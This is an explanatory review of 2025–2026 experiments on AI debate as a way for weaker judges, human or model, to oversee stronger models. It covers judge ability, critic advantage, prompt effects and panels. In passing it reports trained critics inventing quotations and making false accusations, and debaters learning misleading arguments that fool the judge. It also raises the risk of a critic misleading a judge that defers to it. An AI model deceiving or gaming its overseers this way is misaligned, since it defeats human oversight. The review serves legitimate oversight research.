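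Jiang and colleagues tested three judges (GPT-4o-mini, the small open model Gemma 3 4B, and GPT-4) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers. They ranked the judges separately on each of three benchmarks by how well they answered alone. The cooperative protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the lowest-ranked judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two higher-ranked groups. They concluded that weak judges can more easily check an agreed answer, while stronger ones can get useful information from the disagreement.

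The judge has little to do in the cooperative protocol. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. A better judge can therefore improve results substantially in debate but hardly at all in the cooperative protocol. For the same reason, the cooperative protocol offers little protection when both advisers settle on a wrong answer.

The differences between judges are less certain than they look. The comparison used 367 questions, so each average has a margin of error of roughly 7 points if the results under the two protocols are independent. The ranking of the judges is also doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% alone on GPQA and Gemma 3 4B scored 26.2%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

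GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B both scored 22.8% on GPQA questions on their own, but they weren't equally good judges. After GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, two Chinese open models, debated the questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 3 4B scored 46.8%.

Gemma's score doubled entirely because the debate narrowed its options to two, not because it judged the arguments well. The researchers had made sure that one of the two debaters was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. GPT-4o-mini did better than chance, so it must have got something from the arguments.

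The order reversed on multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini scored 32.6% and Gemma scored 41.3% after debates between the same two models. Scores below 50% mean the judges often sided with the wrong debater or chose an answer that neither was defending. A model's usefulness as a judge evidently depends on the set of questions.

Even the judge that was better on GPQA may not have needed a debate. Jiang and colleagues also showed judges two sets of arguments that the advisers had written independently. Averaged over all the benchmarks and both pairs of advisers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma each scored about 8 points higher with these arguments than with a debate, so the exchange of criticism was no more useful to the better judge than to the other.

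In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues wanted a judge that would have to rely on the debate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems when answering normally, so they weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words.

Preliminary experiments with the normal judge found no advantage in letting the solver reply to the critic. With the weakened judge, adding a critic helped, and adding the solver's reply helped more. The solver trained with the weakened judge, a critic and a reply was nearly as accurate on new problems as one trained with the normal judge and only a critic, so the extra debate partly compensated for the weaker judge.

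This result differs from the finding that longer debates made GPT-3.5 Turbo less accurate. One reason may be that the solver and critic trained against the judge, whereas the earlier debaters only followed prompts. Another is that even the weakened Flash Lite may have been able to follow the exchange.

More debate didn't make the arguments more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge was easy to sway when it saw only the critic's arguments, but focused more on the mathematics when the solver could reply.

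In 2026, Carro and colleagues also tested a range of judges with the same debaters. They found that people benefited from debate but most of the weaker models did not.

### The judge's strength or its distance from the debaters

When researchers use a stronger judge but keep the debaters the same, they also narrow the gap in ability between judge and debaters. The experiment can't show which of these two changes affected debate's advantage. To separate them, researchers have to vary the debaters as well.

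Khan and colleagues compared three judges on the same QuALITY tournament debates. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. It also separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly, with a wider range of ratings. Each judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, so a wider gap between debater and judge did not reduce accuracy.

The thirteen-model experiment also suggests that accuracy after a debate depends mostly on the judge's own strength. If debaters' Elo ratings don't change with their capability, the Elo formula gives a judge the same chance of success against every debater. In that case, the chance falls at large capability gaps only because a judge far below a given debater is weak.

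The capability gap between debaters and judge seems to matter more for debate's gain over direct answering when the judge has the same information as the debaters, because the debaters then have to contribute something the judge couldn't work out alone. Jiang and colleagues proved a version of this under simplifying assumptions, showing that advice can be guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. Consistent with that, Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy when judging copies of itself.

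Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the pairs that benefited in their study were also the most capable ones, so a large gap between critic and judge probably helps only if the judge can check what the critic says.

The results suggest that debate helps when the judge is able enough to follow the arguments and, if the judge can see all the information, when the debaters know more than it does. The evidence for a minimum ability is better, since Gemma 7B failed to benefit even when it had to rely on the debaters for information. The evidence about the gap between debaters and judge comes from a few pairs of models, and most researchers measured that gap by general reputation or benchmark scores, which predicted judging ability poorly in the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with Gemma 3 4B.

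The thirteen-model design could give a better test. For the two datasets with nothing hidden, researchers would need only 520 more answers, one from each model on each of the 40 questions, to see which judges gained from which debaters. They would also need more questions, because 20 per dataset are too few to detect a gain of a few points.

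## Code and logic puzzles in 2026: debate helps some model pairs and not others

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured the gap between debaters and judge directly, by comparing how well the critic and the judge each tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge, a setting where earlier studies had found little or no gain over direct answering. Debate beat consultancy with three pairs and made no measurable difference with the other two. The researchers' explanation fits this split, but the judges that benefited did about as well as if they had adopted the critic's verdict.

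### A mostly negative result in February

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on an earlier round of experiments in which debaters wrote their own solutions instead of defending assigned answers, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. Some tasks were Python problems from BigCodeBench+, the researchers' corrected version of an existing benchmark. The others were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

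Across 16 combinations of models, tasks and rules, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, about equally well in 4 and better in 1. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked at least as well in nearly every case.

Debate did the most harm when both debaters had written wrong programs. With the GPT-5 models, the judge reached the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two consultants who never interacted. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections leads the judge to conclude that one of them must be right.

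Faulty tests may have distorted this result, because a program counted as wrong if it failed the benchmark's tests. The first clean-up of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks had found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. A later review found problems in 646. One original task required a series of dates including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted both, and the benchmark counted the judge's verdicts as errors.

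The researchers later blamed such flaws for the high rate at which judges accepted failing programs after a debate (90%, compared with 39% after consultancy). But consultancy used the same tests, so the flaws could explain the difference only if debate had helped judges recognise good programs that the tests wrongly failed. The team abandoned the dataset, so this remains unresolved.

One hopeful result came from choosing the best of four drafts of each speech. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, this raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates between one proposer and one critic, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the programming tasks, the same method slightly favoured consultancy.

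### One solution and one critic

For the May paper, the researchers replaced debates between two rival solutions with proposer-critic debate, because debaters judged only on their own answers had little reason to engage with each other. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both then write rebuttals at the same time. A weaker model from the same family reads the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct.

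The prompts for the programming problems describe a collaborative review. Both participants win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees, and both lose if it is wrong and the critic misses the error. Across the five pairs, the critic agreed with the proposer about 68% to 82% of the time, so most of these debates contained no dispute about the answer.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The researchers also tested two shorter formats. The judge saw only the solution in one, and the solution plus the critic's first statement in the other.

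The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition tasks with hidden tests, and 976 were usable in the main comparison. The logic puzzles were 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles used in February. A puzzle solution counts as correct only if every cell of the grid is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of these puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61%, and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 29%. On the programming problems, the debaters outscored their judges by only 9 to 13 percentage points.

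### Why they report macro-F1

When most solutions are correct, a judge can score well on accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. Suppose a judge accepts *A* correct solutions, rejects *R* incorrect ones and makes *E* errors in total. Its macro-F1 is the average of

2*A* / (2*A* + *E*) and 2*R* / (2*R* + *E*)

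If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.5%, the average of its F1 scores for correct solutions (75%) and incorrect ones (zero). A judge that accepts 50 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the incorrect ones is 70% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 67%. The second judge is 10 points higher in accuracy but almost 30 points higher in macro-F1, so gains in the two metrics aren't comparable.

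Julian Michael, who led the 2023 human experiments, objected that macro-F1 could unfairly favour debate. A judge guessing at random can score higher by accepting about half the solutions than by accepting nearly all of them, and consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) calculated that random guessing at the acceptance rates of one of their judges would score 49.8% for debate and 48.7% for consultancy, so this effect could account for only about one point of a 14-point gain. They also published the changes in accuracy.

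### The five pairs

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
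| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

(All columns except the last give macro-F1 as a percentage. The leads come from unrounded scores.)

The three large gains remain significant after a correction for testing five pairs. The puzzle gains are less precise because 120 tasks leave a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. For the two pairs without a gain, the study would probably have detected an improvement of 3 to 5 points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

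Debate's gains don't seem to come from giving judges more text to read. On the programming problems, the researchers gave the Qwen judges two independent consultants instead of one. This made no significant difference to the 35B judge and made the 4B judge worse.

With all three successful pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after consultancy, and rejected only a few more correct ones. One programming problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program reported that this was impossible only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest total any tree can have is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no error and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a tree with three nodes and a requested total of 3, saw that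 the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

### How the prompt doubled one gain

The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the code on an example before deciding. The researchers suspected these instructions were causing mistakes. In one case, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. So the researchers removed the instructions and had the models judge the same transcripts again. They also tried Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, as the judge.

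| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 (not significant) |

The simpler prompt cut the lead from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge perform worse when it had no critic. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not rerun the logic puzzles with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points could be inflated in the same way.

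A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form. Debate still had no significant lead with that model pair.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

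Whether debate helps depends on the critic's advantage over the judge. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true of the debaters in all five pairs, including the two where debate didn't help. The following accuracy figures are calculated from the researchers' error counts.

| Pair | Judge with solution only | Critic | Judge after debate |
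|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini, logic | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus, logic | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss, code | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 75% | 76% | 78% |

The critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge in the pairs where debate helped, and about as accurate or slightly less accurate in the others.

To test the condition about checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read sample transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. Judges in the successful pairs did this kind of checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%.

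In one gpt-oss transcript, the judge accepted an incorrect program with 99% confidence, even though the critic had identified an input on which it failed. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table of checks in which the program printed 1 for zero and had a special rule for that input, but the program contained no such rule.

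A single AI reviewer produced these ratings, and no human checked a sample of them. The fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain, but the reviewer may have counted text that only looked like checking as real checking.

### Rebuttals added nothing measurable

In the successful pairs, judges did about as well with only the critic's first statement as with the full debate. Macro-F1 scores differed by less than 1.5 points, and the two formats produced the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks. For the Gemini pair, the rebuttals changed one of 120 verdicts.

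The transcripts suggest why. In one programming problem, the critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and rejected it. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and stood by its mistake after the proposer quoted the row again.

A full debate between the Opus models cost about $1.55 per puzzle, twice as much as the critic's first statement plus a verdict. For this use, Elasky and colleagues recommend a single independent critique. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that the solver's reply helped a weak judge.

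It does weaken the link to the 2018 proposal. Michael commented that the method sounded more like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra steps built around it, than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models under both competitive and partly cooperative rules.

### How well the explanation holds up

Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether debate needs both conditions or only one. Coincidence is also a serious possibility with only five pairs, because any unrelated trait that divides them three to two has a one in ten chance of matching the observed split.

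General capability is one such trait, and it may help explain the result. The successful pairs were the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge "a capabilities story", in which the weakest judges check less often and make more mistakes when they do. The type of task is also correlated with the result. Debate helped both pairs that worked on puzzles but only one of the three that worked on code, and no weak pair attempted the puzzles.

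The change of judge is better evidence for the critic's advantage because the critic's statements stayed the same. Debate's lead shrank with a judge that was better at classifying solutions alone, as the explanation predicts. Checking was not tested in a similar way. One such test would be to give the gpt-oss judge the transcripts from the stronger Qwen critic. If the judge still did not improve, a better critic would not be enough.

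The results also raise doubts about what the judges' checking achieved. After a debate, the successful judges were about as accurate as the critic, so using the critic's verdict alone would have worked nearly as well. In June, Elasky and colleagues reported that the stronger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier emphasis on verification.

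That description is slightly too strong, since the judge did catch some of the critic's errors. But it also rejected some of the critic's sound criticism or approval, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead the judge. In oversight, where a critic might try to, a judge whose accuracy depends on the critic's would offer little protection.

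### Mathematics and the missing cross-family test

The June update also added mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy with two of the three pairs tested. One of those two was the gpt-oss pair, which debate had not helped on code. Whether debate helps a pair of models can therefore depend on the type of problem.

| Pair, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
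| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Consultancy was a poor baseline here because the proposer's speeches made every judge worse. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate raised the stronger Qwen pair's macro-F1 by about 5 points, made no difference for gpt-oss and lowered the weaker Qwen pair's score. On code and logic, by contrast, the three large gains remain with either baseline.

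The mathematics labels are also harder to interpret. In May, the researchers left mathematics out of the main experiments because models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems. A critic that finds a real flaw in such a solution counts as wrong because the final answer is right.

Every pair in the study came from a single model family. A reader pointed out that a judge may follow arguments from a related model more easily, but that the two may also share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots more likely and said they would run cross-family tests within days and update the paper. The June version still contains only same-family pairs, and the team doesn't appear to have published cross-family results since.

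Software can check answers in code, puzzles and mathematics, but Elasky and colleagues ultimately want to supervise work such as research proposals and experimental plans. In November, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at checking research.

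## A 2026 study in which debate helped people but not most model judges

Elasky and colleagues used only models as judges. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study in which both people and models judged debates about the same questions. People became more accurate after a debate, but most models did not. The human gain is probably real, though smaller than the main reported figure. The contrast with the models is harder to interpret, because the models could already answer most of the questions before the debate and the people couldn't.

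### Measuring beliefs in people and assigning them to models

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten technologies that most people know little about. One statement in each pair was true. For example, one pair was about the Joint European Torus, an experimental nuclear fusion reactor. The true statement was that it had released a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had failed to produce any plasma. No outside experts checked the statements.

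Each technology also had a pair of general claims, for example that humans have or haven't achieved controlled fusion. People first chose between these claims, which showed whether their general belief was correct or mistaken. The researchers kept the two groups roughly balanced. Each person then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and answered again. The first choice between the specific statements takes the place of a separate direct-answering condition. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing. The study analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

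Models mostly chose the true statements, so the researchers had to assign them mistaken beliefs, mainly through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). There they stated a general belief and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". Each model judged the debates with the correct belief and again with the mistaken one, and most also judged them with no assigned belief.

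With three small open models, the researchers also tried demographic personas and a method called persona capping, which changes a model's internal activity. They recorded that activity while the model answered as various characters, such as an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying. The average difference from its normal activity gave a direction *v*. While the model judged, they adjusted its activity *h* in eight layers:

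*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Capping raises the activity along *v* to the threshold *τ* if it is below *τ*, and otherwise changes nothing. Capping alone worked poorly, since the models' first answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time. They matched 76% of the time with the system prompt alone and 79% with all three methods together. In people, general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

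### How much people gained

In the main debate condition, 41.3% of the 92 participants had the right answer before the debate and 57.6% had it afterward (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Unlike the 2023 finding from New York University, this result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Among the 80 people who questioned a lone adviser, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

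The low starting score makes the gain look larger. Every other group of people in the study started between 50% and 52%. If a group scores badly partly through unlucky guesses, its score will tend to rise when its members answer again, even if they learned nothing from the debate.

The result can be checked against two other groups, whose members also read a debate and answered individually before discussing it with others. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

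| Group | People | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate condition | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Later discussed it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

Together, the three groups gained about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5, which is a better estimate than the 16 points in the main condition. Their combined score of 190 right out of 324 is also significantly better than guessing, while 53 out of 92 is not.

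The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate (margin of error about 15), and the change in accuracy from first to second answer was about 19 points better (margin about 17). The consultancy figure was also predictable, because an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time tends to leave judges near 50%. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

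In the main condition, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with a mistaken general belief, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Among those who started with a correct belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

People would have done much better on these questions by accepting a model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of them correctly without any debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight methods need to beat simply deferring to a model. In their preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone answered 75% of questions correctly. People who could talk to the model and read one argument for each answer scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

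Deferring to the model works only while it is usually right and not deceptive. The 58.6% measures performance against a strong model that argued for the false answer in every debate. The two figures measure different things, but a company deciding how to use people's time would need both.

### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 50.56% of the time before the debate and 58.43% after it. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers to related questions. But the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction, and would have given about 0.14 without it.

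The paper points out that people scored almost the same on the new question as others did on the debated one. The difference was 0.8 points, but its 95% interval runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

Requiring each debater to argue from a general claim also made some transfer likely. In the debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, the debater with the true statement mentioned that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976. The related question asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A reader who now knows that Concorde was in service can work out the answer. Learning this from a debate would be useful, but it would not show that the reader had become better at judging arguments about supersonic aircraft.

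### What the models already knew

The table gives the accuracy of the five larger models before and after a debate. Asterisks mark changes that were significant after correction.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, half of them mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40%* | 51.51% → 52.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86%* |
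| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |

With no assigned belief, the models' average accuracy was 88.2% before the debate and 88.3% after it. GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044), and Claude Sonnet 4's decline fell just short of significance (p = .068). Both results depend on few answers. GPT-5.2 changed 13 wrong answers to right ones and 2 right answers to wrong ones. Each pair of statements appeared twice, with the arguments in both orders, so these 15 changes could involve as few as eight pairs.

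The models had much less room to improve than people did. Measured by the share of errors eliminated, GPT-5.2, the only model with a significant gain, benefited more than the people did. It eliminated 11 of its 30 errors (37%), while the 324 people eliminated 33 of their 167 (20%).

The instructions may explain part of Claude's loss. Before the debate, the researchers asked only which statement was correct. Their published prompt for the final verdict restricted judges to their prior belief and the debate, and added "Do not rely on general knowledge". The paper includes no separate version for judges without an assigned belief. If those judges received this one, the researchers were telling a model that could already answer most of the questions not to use its general knowledge. The prompt also included the judge's first answer, which may have reduced the effect of that instruction. The researchers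 told human judges not to look anything up, but don't appear to have asked them to ignore what they knew.

No model improved significantly both with and without assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved only without them, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only with them. Testing just one of these conditions would have led to a different conclusion about which models benefit from debate.

A model that is assigned a belief may also be acting more than believing. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86% to 99% when its assigned belief was correct, but lowered it from 17% to 6% when the belief was mistaken. GPT-5.2 therefore followed the assigned belief more closely after hearing both sides, whereas people with mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the people, and its accuracy with a mistaken belief rose from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that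 the instructions may have seemed contradictory, since judges had to answer from the assigned perspective but also change their minds if the debate gave them good reason.

### Small models that favour the first argument

The three open models did worse after a debate when they had no assigned belief. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, the only significant drop.

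The order of the arguments had a large effect on Llama's and Gemma's accuracy. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers found no such effect for Claude Sonnet 4.

If these models chose the first side by default on some questions and weighed the arguments on the rest, the gap in accuracy between the two orders gives the share of default choices, about 41% for Llama and 40% for Gemma. On the remaining questions, Llama would be right about 72% of the time, close to its score before the debate, so position bias could explain most of its loss. Gemma would be right only 46% of the time, so it must also have had trouble with the arguments.

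Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 under every method of assigning beliefs, so it was not a useful warning of error. People's confidence was more informative. Among people in the main condition and the group that later deliberated together, those at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both gains). Weighted voting after the debate had the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but it produced only two more correct answers across the 72 groups than majority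 voting did.

Voting improved accuracy by about as much as expected, since a majority of three people who each have an independent 59% chance of being right will be right 63% of the time. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy further. After people talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although they became more confident.

With ordinary voting, the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and panels of seven did no better. In half the panels, the researchers had given most of the judges a mistaken belief. After the debate, three-judge panels with a mistaken majority were right 12% of the time, compared with 95% for the other three-judge panels. The average near 50% therefore mainly reflects the assigned beliefs and is weak evidence of how a normal panel would perform.

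Requiring the copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, which was 3 points above their pre-debate score of 61.3%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive.

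### The same question with COVID-19 claims

A year earlier, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had compared people and models with prior beliefs as judges. It used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm views. GPT-4o debated with access to web sources, some reliable and some not, which the judges couldn't open. On the COVID-19 claims, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Across both topics, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

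The human advantage on COVID-19 may be partly due to who took part. The researchers first ran the consultancy sessions with 68 people, then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group who had already practised the task.

Both studies found that people who start with mistaken beliefs can benefit from debate, although debate beat consultancy by only 4.7 points for COVID-19 sceptics. In the earlier study, debate also beat consultancy with every type of model judge, whereas Carro and colleagues found no significant difference. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model they tested with both methods.

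Qwen2.5-7B judged in both studies. On COVID-19, it was right 70.7% of the time after a debate, 19 points better than after consultancy. On the little-known technologies, it was about 10 points less accurate after a debate than in its first answers, though the difference was not significant. The first result compares debate with consultancy and the second compares it with the judge's own first answers, so the two don't contradict each other. The studies also used different debaters, evidence and prompts.

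Assigning beliefs to model judges also had different effects in the two studies. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o scored 69.8% with no persona and up to 78.5% when it played one of the human participants, including that person's views. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o scored 84.85% after a debate with no assigned belief and 60.86% with one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the beliefs they assigned may have overridden more of what the models knew. They also say that models without assigned beliefs were more accurate than people in both studies, but in the COVID-19 study these models and people were about equally accurate.

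### Using models as stand-ins for people

Researchers use model judges to replace people as overseers and to predict how people would judge. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, because replacing people requires accuracy, while predicting their judgments requires making mistakes similar to theirs.

In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o and the human judges were each right about 70% of the time after debates. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have given the same verdict on 58% of claims. They agreed on 67.9%, only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. In debates, giving GPT-4o personas made it more accurate but not better at imitating the people the personas were based on. Agreement was 66.1%, even though the higher accuracy would have raised chance agreement to about 61%. It would be useful to compare these figures with how often two people agree about the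 same transcript.

On QuALITY, a model judge's result would have predicted the human one fairly well, since Khan and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 Turbo gained about equally from debate, although people were more accurate throughout. In the 2026 study, the models were more accurate than people, but most of them did not gain from debate. Replacing people with models can therefore underestimate accuracy on one task and overestimate it on another. The choice of model also matters, because a team would have concluded that the 2026 debates did harm if it had tested them only on Claude Sonnet 4, but that they worked if it had used only GPT-5.2.

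Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. In experiments with hidden QuALITY stories, neither human nor model judges knew the text, and debate helped both. In the 2026 study, only the people lacked the facts. If this explanation is right, debate might help a model as much as a person on questions the model couldn't answer alone. The study can't confirm this, because nearly all the uninformed judges were human. Repeating it with technologies announced after the models' training would test whether the difference comes from what judges know or from whether they are human.

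Prior beliefs are another reason for caution about model judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used a single model judge and warns that such a judge may not reproduce human judgment on subjective questions. Model judges are still useful for testing many versions of a protocol, since human verdicts take time and money. Before relying on the results, researchers could show people a sample of the same transcripts and compare verdicts question by question, because similar average scores can hide frequent disagreement.

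## From prompted debaters to trained ones: do the earlier results carry over?

Like most debate experiments, Carro and colleagues' study prompted a model, Claude Opus 4.5, to debate without training it to do so. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters by having them practise against each other and learn from the judge's verdicts. Researchers have since trained debaters on reading comprehension and mathematics, and found gains on both. But training also made the problem of debaters fooling the judge much worse, because they learn from its verdicts which misleading arguments work.

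### What training could change

The theory describes debate at equilibrium, where neither debater could win more often by arguing differently. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, honest argument should win there. A prompted model may be far from equilibrium because it argues the way its general training taught it to and has not been trained on this judge's decisions.

A null result from prompting may disappear after training. For example, a debater that ignores its opponent's best point could learn from its losses to answer it. A gain may disappear too. If a certain phrase always fools the judge but the model uses it in only one answer in 10,000, a debater that picks the best of 16 drafts will find it about once in 600 turns. Training rewards the phrase whenever it appears, so it can end up in nearly every answer.

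Training also changes what researchers want to measure. In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues on Google DeepMind's debate team explain that they use the critic only to make the training signal accurate. Once the model is deployed, they keep only the first debater's opening answer. They therefore care about whether the trained model gives better answers, whereas most earlier studies measured whether the judge gave better verdicts.

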